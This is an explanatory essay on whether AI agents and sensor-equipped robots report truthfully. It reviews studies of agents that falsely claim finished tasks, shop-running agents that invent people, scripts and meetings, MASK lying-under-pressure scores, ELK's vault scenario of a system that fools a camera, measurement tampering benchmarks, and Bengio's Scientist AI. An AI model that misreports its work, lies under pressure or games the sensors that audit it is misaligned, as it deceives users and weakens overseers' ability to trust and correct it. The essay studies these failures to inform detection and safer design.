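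*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes, which make searches faster. After two tests passed, the agent said all tasks were complete, but for tables with a certain kind of key, the code stopped before it made sure that the indexes existed. In another case, an agent assured the user that a program would start without hanging, although its test hadn't run the program's actual services. The 69% is a share of the unfaithful claims, so it doesn't measure how often agents make them.

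*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents that fail a task claim to have succeeded, by comparing what they said with the contents of the database in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models, so such false claims aren't inevitable. Some agents had only read the data before they declared the task done. Language models that judged the transcripts tended to accept confident closing messages. If developers used such judges to assign rewards, they would be training agents to write confident endings.

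*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks after changing the conditions, for example by forging a website's response. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of these runs, and 54–85% of those declarations were false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs. Their declarations were false 55% and 58% of the time, which is within the range of the four agents. Because they declared completion less often, only about 36% and 38% of all their runs ended in a false declaration.

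In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and stopped. The agent had acted and seen a result, but the result was false. It could have found this out by checking a second source, the order's status page.

### Robots that report they have finished

In Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. They received camera images, contact signals and reports of whether each movement had gone through. They decided for themselves when to stop, and a hidden program then checked whether they had really done the task. Each agent made 75 attempts. These are the results for the three strongest:

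| Agent | Successes | Failures | Failures that the agent called successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | 37 | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 (27%) |

If the agents also claimed success whenever they succeeded, about 5% of GPT-6 Astra's claims of success were false, compared with about a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. Much of this difference comes from skill, since an agent that fails less has fewer failures to misreport. GPT-6 Astra may also misreport a smaller share of its failures, but this is less certain because it had only 20 failures, of which it misreported three.

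The robot's feedback didn't show the agents whether a task had succeeded. A message that the arm has reached its target is accurate even if the arm dropped the cup on the way. Lyu and colleagues found failed attempts in which the robot had completed the movements the agent asked for.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, more fully separated doing a task from reporting the result. They gave 20 models 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. Each model saw only what the robot's camera showed and had to end with a report, which a program checked against the true state of the house. In some tasks, much like the question about the stove, the model had to look at an object and report whether it was on or off, or open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90% of these, GPT-5.4 on 72% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 46%.

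Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each brought about the required state in about 40% of the tasks. Doubao also gave a correct report in 37% of all tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17%. InternVL typically failed by running out of steps without reporting anything, so its lower score doesn't show that it is less truthful than Doubao. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more typically failed by making false reports.

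In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the AI safety company Andon Labs had models control a real robot, a small wheeled one that had to deliver butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. In one task, the robot had to wait until the recipient confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and was back on its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could reply. In another task, the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map. The robot had a camera, but no model detected that the person was missing and sent a message asking where they were. The benchmark scored the tasks but not the messages, so it gives examples of unsupported statements without measuring how often models made them.

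*Butter-Bench* also provides evidence on whether training for robots can make a model worse at some tasks. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained further to reason about the physical world, completed 27% of the tasks, while the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40%. The training may not have caused the gap, because Google may have built the robotics model on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xu and colleagues found clearer evidence of a decline in a simulated kitchen. A model that trained on examples of grasping became more sensitive to changes in its actions, but its successes at opening drawers fell from 28 out of 30 to 17. With four times as much training, they recovered to 26.

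These losses of skill don't show that a model forgets facts. But LLaMA got worse at reading and arithmetic after full training on images, and robot training can also change all of a model's weights, so forgetting is worth checking for. Developers could ask the model the same factual questions before and after robot training, with the camera off.

### Months of running a shop

Longer experiments show whether a correction lasts. For Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It had no body, but it set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, and it got plenty of feedback from sales, its bank balance and complaints. For a time, it still told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned its discounts for staff, who were nearly all its customers, it announced a plan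 to end the discounts, but offered them again within days.

Correcting the agent sometimes led it to make more false statements. The agent described a conversation about restocking with a colleague named Sarah, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes. It then wrote a record of a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and said someone had altered it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human.

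Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, describes seven such vending machines and several models in its *Safety Report August 2025*. The agents sometimes told customers something false about an order, but usually corrected themselves when challenged. These errors could occur when the right information no longer fitted into the model's input, or when the agent failed to check with a tool. A challenge can fix such errors because the facts are easy to look up.

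In other cases it made things worse. An agent running on GPT-5 said that it used a script to fill shopping carts on Amazon. When an employee doubted this and asked for the script's name, the agent gave a name and a list of inputs, though no such script existed. Another agent, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, invented a team that set prices. Asked who was on it, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and then gave the customer four, so missing information didn't cause the false answer. Andon Labs reports that nearly all the deception it found consisted of inventing something to please a customer.

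Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer Claude models had to check prices and delivery times with research tools before making an offer. The quoted prices and waits increased but became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of its most effective changes, but *Project Vend* gives no count of false statements, and the models and tools changed at the same time. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It was a poor independent check because it ran on the same model and shared many of the first agent's blind spots.

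In 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco managed by an AI called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used a smaller Gemini model for speech. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, says that Luna told a reporter the store sold tea when it didn't. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the store as an AI incident, partly because of false statements like this. But Luna kept better track of how much money it had than the earlier vending agents, which continued buying when close to bankruptcy.

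Records helped Luna only when it checked them. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy while an employee kept arriving late, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It applied the rules only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for them.

### When results change what an agent says

Chen and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether feedback improves models' statements as well as their performance. They repeated some of their tasks with signals about whether each action had worked, modelled on those a physical robot gets from its own body. Most models then performed the tasks better, but reports improved only for models that already based them on what they had achieved. The other models continued to give false reports or leave them out.

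Asking an agent how things stand also has limited use. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that a direct question often gets an agent to report what it had left out, but doesn't correct a false report. The shopkeepers' invented script and pricing team fit this pattern. A new measurement would give an agent a better reason to change its answer than another question does.

Feedback therefore seems to improve a statement when the result directly shows what the statement is about and the agent checks it before speaking. "The arm reached its target" does not confirm a claim about a cup, nor does "request received" confirm a claim about a refund. The shop's price checks met both conditions, and its quotes improved without retraining.

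Training could have the same effect if developers rewarded accurate reports as well as completed tasks. The hidden programs in the two robot benchmarks already compare reports with what happened, and developers could use similar programs to set those rewards. OpenAI did something similar when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that its browsing tool was broken.

None of these experiments compared the statements of two otherwise identical agents, one trained on the results of its actions and the other on written accounts of the same results. They also tested only statements about the task at hand, so they don't show whether a robot that has learned to report accurately on stoves would still make up a person's birthday.

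## Whether a system with sensors tells people what it knows

A robot that usually reports accurately whether a stove is on may still falsely say it is off when its owner clearly wants to hear that. Most tests of truthfulness can't detect this because they compare a model's answers only with the facts, so a model can raise its score just by learning more. To measure honesty, researchers also have to find out what the model takes to be true.

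### Honesty under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a claim whose truth the researchers know, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. **Belief:** the researchers ask about the claim three times in neutral terms and, if it is a yes-or-no matter, add two related questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B.
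2. **Pressure:** in a separate conversation, a prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. The reply contains the model's statement, S.
3. **Comparison:** another language model works out what each reply claims. If S differs from B, the model has lied. If B differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate.

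When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 45%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%, the lowest rate among the ten models in the main comparison. Ren and colleagues also ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them, a rough guide to capability. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60).

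The second correlation may exaggerate the decline. A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently has no belief to contradict, so the benchmark never counts its reply as a lie. Larger models answer more consistently, so more of their replies can be counted as lies. *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post about the paper, reports that other versions of the score gave weaker but still negative correlations. The researchers are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

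Some of these lies may also be closer to acting, since the prompts often give the model a role to play. To check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. So the model could usually tell which of its statements were false, though this doesn't show whether it meant to deceive.

### Newer models

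Some later models have much higher honesty scores, which measure the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie. The top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, are about 96%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model with several others, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Anthropic's figures for its own models.

| Model | Honesty score | Source |
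|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | Ren and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| Code World Model | about 45% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

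The sources used different sets of examples, so small differences in score mean little. A high score also doesn't mean that a model usually told the truth. Scale Labs' leaderboard counts a reply as not lying if it is evasive or concerns a claim on which the model has no clear belief. Between 25% and 35% of a typical model's replies were of these kinds, so a model with a score of 96% might have stated its belief in only about two-thirds of cases.

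Progress has been uneven. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports that most of seven newer models still fit the old pattern, while two were both very accurate and much more honest than the pattern predicts. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. But it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, so a developer can evidently improve one kind of honesty while another gets worse.

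Researchers can also change a model's honesty without telling it anything new. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B while it wrote, which raised its honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest on facts that the model already knew or that the prompt supplied. Rewards for guessing can also change how often a model bluffs without changing what it knows.

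None of these tests involved sensors. The closest cases are the 274 public examples in which the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. A sensor reading would also reach the model as part of its input. Better vision doesn't seem to guarantee good behaviour. In late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led a set of vision tests that included navigation and intuitive physics, but came ninth on a safety index. This is only weak evidence about honesty, because MASK was just one of the index's six tests.

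### What a camera gives a system to lie about

A text-only model has no belief about whether a particular stove is on, so it can bluff about the stove but can't lie about it. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions about the stove, each with pressure to say "off", and its honesty score is the percentage of its answers that aren't lies. Without a camera, it scores 100% whatever it says. Now suppose a camera shows it the answer to 70 of the questions, and it contradicts what it detected in 30% of those. It then tells 21 lies and scores 79%. The owner gets 49 answers that report what the camera shows, up from none, but the assistant is less honest by this measure.

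A body also makes it possible to mislead people without saying anything. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models play a version of the game Among Us in Minecraft's three-dimensional world. Two of the eight players are secretly "imposters", who try to eliminate the others without getting caught. From 48 recorded games, the researchers listed 23 kinds of deception, 12 in speech and 11 in action, such as pretending to work on a task. When they compared models, imitating an ordinary player's behaviour most clearly distinguished the winning imposters from the losing ones.

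Better information helped the imposters. Normally they had a full map with the other players' last known positions. When Ahn and colleagues limited the imposters to what they could see from where they stood, the imposters eliminated nobody in ten games. The game's rules tell the imposters to deceive, so the study doesn't indicate how often a household robot would deceive. It does illustrate that accurate beliefs help an agent whose goal requires deception.

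### The vault and its two reporters

MASK treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. A model could have learned to give the answers people expect even to these questions, and it would then look honest on MASK because its answers never change. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how ordinary training could produce such a model.

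They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, and people watch through a camera. The system works like this:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows the plan.
2. People judge which predicted footage looks good. The system learns to imitate their judgments and searches for a plan whose footage they would approve of.
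3. Under some plans, the camera will still show the diamond after it has gone. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor has to represent somehow that the camera no longer shows what is in the room.
4. The developers want access to that information, so they add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"
5. They train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the right answer.

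Training could produce two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" translates what the predictor represents about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that.

| Case | Diamond in the footage? | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
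| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Someone deceives the camera | Yes | No | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get every answer right. Training adjusts a model only to reduce its errors, so nothing in the data favours the direct translator. If a person misled by the footage wrongly labels a case "yes", that label favours the human simulator, which also answers "yes" and is marked correct.

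The difference can be put in symbols. Let v(w) be the footage that the camera produces in a situation w. The human simulator's answer depends only on v(w), so if

v(w₁) = v(w₂),

it gives the same answer in w₁ and w₂, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. It is truth-tracking only where the footage is. The direct translator can answer differently, because its answer depends on what the predictor represents about the room. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal built on such pairs, which would reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. A reporter could still be sensitive to the difference and describe it wrongly.

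This failure is hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, and say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They think the direct translator may be the more natural result, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies by open models. On kinds of cases that weren't in the training data, the detectors barely did better than models that were only instructed to look for lies. The experiment didn't directly test the vault problem, since the detectors judged other models' statements, but it shows how hard it can be to apply what a model learns from cases with known answers to new kinds of cases.

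### Why another sensor helps but isn't enough

The obvious remedy is more sensors. A scale under the diamond would expose many thefts that the camera misses, so a person who sees the data from both will make fewer mistakes. The human simulator will also make fewer mistakes, because its answers match what that person would conclude.

Some false appearances may survive, and the search for good-looking plans makes them more likely to matter. Suppose that the system considers 100,000 plans. Ten of them really protect the diamond, and 100 lose it but leave every reading normal. If the system picks at random among the plans that look good, it picks one that loses the diamond 91% of the time. Now add sensors, each of which exposes nine-tenths of the remaining bad plans:

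| Extra sensors | Plans that protect the diamond | Plans that only seem to | Chance of picking a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9% |

Two extra sensors help a lot, but a more capable system might consider a thousand times as many plans, including more that every sensor misses. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but not relying on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat them and because it would be dangerous to depend on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They would rather have a reporter that flags misleading readings.

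An extra sensor may well be enough for today's household robots. A robot that plans how to make tea has few ways to affect a sensor that measures current in the fuse box, and it has no reason to try unless its reward depends on the reading.

### Good readings and bad results

Developers often base rewards on readings because they can't directly measure what they want. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studied what happens when a system affects several measurements so that a failure looks like a success, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets in which each example has several measurements and a true outcome. One dataset is a version of the vault in computer code. Another consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and an auditor checks the result.

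Some examples are simple enough that people can trust the measurements. In the rest, the measurements may be good even when the outcome is bad, and the method under test isn't told when this happens. In the harder part of the vault set, all the measurements were good in half of the examples, but the diamond was gone in a fifth of that half. The method must tell the real successes from the false ones, and its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one.

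For comparison, Roger and colleagues trained models on the true outcomes. These models solved the vault set easily, so the examples contained enough information to do so. Without the true outcomes, the best methods beat simple ones on most of the sets but fell short of what was possible. The researchers created the false successes themselves, so no AI system misled anyone in these tests. The results indicate how hard such cases are to detect but can't show how often they would arise.

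Later work at the Alignment Research Center looks for differences in how a model reaches its prediction. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the goal as distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.

People outside the system can also make its sensors give false readings. In one version of the profit stories, outsiders interfere with the measurements to make a successful AI look like a failure. In the vault example, the thief may be the one who makes the camera show a false picture. Whether the system is then dishonest depends on what it has detected. If someone makes a kitchen camera show a cold stove and the robot has no other evidence, its report that the stove is off is honest but false. A second, independent sensor would help. The robot is dishonest if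 it has detected the interference and still reports what the picture shows.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio expected language models to extend to sensing and eventually to movement, but he also thinks that systems which pursue goals are dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. Agents already make false reports of success, but Bengio and his colleagues are also concerned that a system trained to achieve results may learn that false statements help to achieve them. The fitness assistant might learn this from its remark about the user's heart.

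Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea. In July 2026 it released a mathematical safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and his colleagues see two risks in current training. Models that learn to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models that learn from people's approval may learn to influence people.

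Their design changes both. First, it separates claims from facts. If a website says that a stove model is safe, the training data records "this website said that the stove is safe", and the truth of the claim remains something to estimate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts. The system can then try to explain why people say things instead of learning to say them itself. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. The developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data to approximate

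P(y | x, D),

the probability of a statement y given a context x and the data D. If y is "the stove is on", the owner's wish to hear "no" can't make "no" a better answer. The owner's wish might be evidence about the stove, but pleasing the owner earns nothing.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" for predictions that are calibrated and that the predictor doesn't choose for their effects. Such a predictor can still be wrong. Their main theorem concerns harms that would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors. It says that

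chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors that fit the training objective equally well. C measures how much more common training could make them. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem is not in doubt, but no one has measured C or R for a real system. The paper argues that R is small because few predictors would make the specific, coordinated mistakes that would make them dangerous, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those mistakes.

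LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictor's answers. Honest mistakes matter in a kitchen, because wrongly reporting "off" even once can start a fire.

The proposal also leaves the vault problem partly open. The predictor must explain its answers in ordinary language, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. But its internal states might contain information that its explanations leave out. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a summary of a talk by Bengio, expresses the more modest hope that such a system wouldn't lie, though it might withhold what it knows.

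This objection applies to training on the results of action, not to sensors. A Scientist AI might depend on sensors more than a chatbot does, since measurements are among the few things it accepts as facts. Developers would then have to be careful about what they record. If someone has hidden a flame from a camera's view, "the camera showed no flame" is still true, but recording "there was no flame" would add a falsehood to what the system accepts as fact.

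### Leaving the experiments to people

Silver and Sutton would reply that a system that can't experiment will learn less. Like the kitchen robot, a Scientist AI couldn't work out how the fan and the light are wired just by watching.

The system could ask someone to press the switch, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using the system to help human researchers, and LawZero expects it to suggest hypotheses. It could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations, and a person could decide whether to run it. Under the rules that Bengio and colleagues propose, developers can't use the result in the training run that produced the predictor, but they can add it to the data for a later run. A user could presumably also include the new reading in the context that comes with each question and get a better answer at once.

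For the kitchen wiring, the system loses almost nothing by giving up action. It would lose much more in learning to grip a cup, which may take thousands of attempts with small corrections after each. People can collect that data with robots, but a system that chooses its own attempts can concentrate on the ones where it performs worst. So giving up action probably matters little for questions that a few well-chosen experiments can settle, but a lot for physical skills.

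A system that recommends experiments has some influence over its future data. It might recommend only experiments that would confirm its views. Bengio and colleagues answer that the current training run doesn't reward this, because its data is fixed. People can also run experiments that the system didn't suggest.

Separate software could carry out the experiments instead. LawZero's plan leaves searches and tool use to code that people can inspect, with a safeguard that blocks answers or actions the predictor rates as too risky. This would recover much of the speed, but the argument doesn't cover the safety of the combined system.

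### Sensors that check the speaker

Sensors can also make dishonesty easier to detect. An owner who can't see the kitchen has only the robot's report to rely on, but a current sensor that sends readings to the owner's phone lets the owner check that report.

Suppose that a false "everything is off" earns a robot g points in training if nobody catches it and loses it L points if somebody does, while an honest report earns nothing either way. If the chance of getting caught is p, lying pays on average only when

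(1 − p) × g > p × L, or p < g / (g + L).

If a robot gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 9 from a detected one, it has nothing to gain on average from lying once the chance of getting caught reaches 10%. Checking one report in five against a reliable sensor would be more than enough to deter it. But if the robot could make the sensor agree with its false report half the time, the chance of getting caught would fall to 10%, and the penalty would no longer discourage lying. The check therefore works only if the robot has little influence over the sensor.

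A check like this catches false statements whatever their cause, but people also need a record of what the robot received to tell whether it lied or misread its camera. Even a clear picture of a flame may not be enough to tell. LLaVA-OneVision's internal states still contained information about a dog's fifth leg when it answered "four", and few people would call that a lie. To help separate lies from mistakes, researchers could use a test like MASK, asking the robot about the same burner neutrally and under pressure and comparing both answers with the current sensor's log.

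Once a check becomes part of training, a system may learn to satisfy the check instead of telling the truth. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some sensors out of training and using them only for audits. If the system's reports rarely contradict the training sensors but often contradict the audit sensors, the system has learned which of its statements people check.
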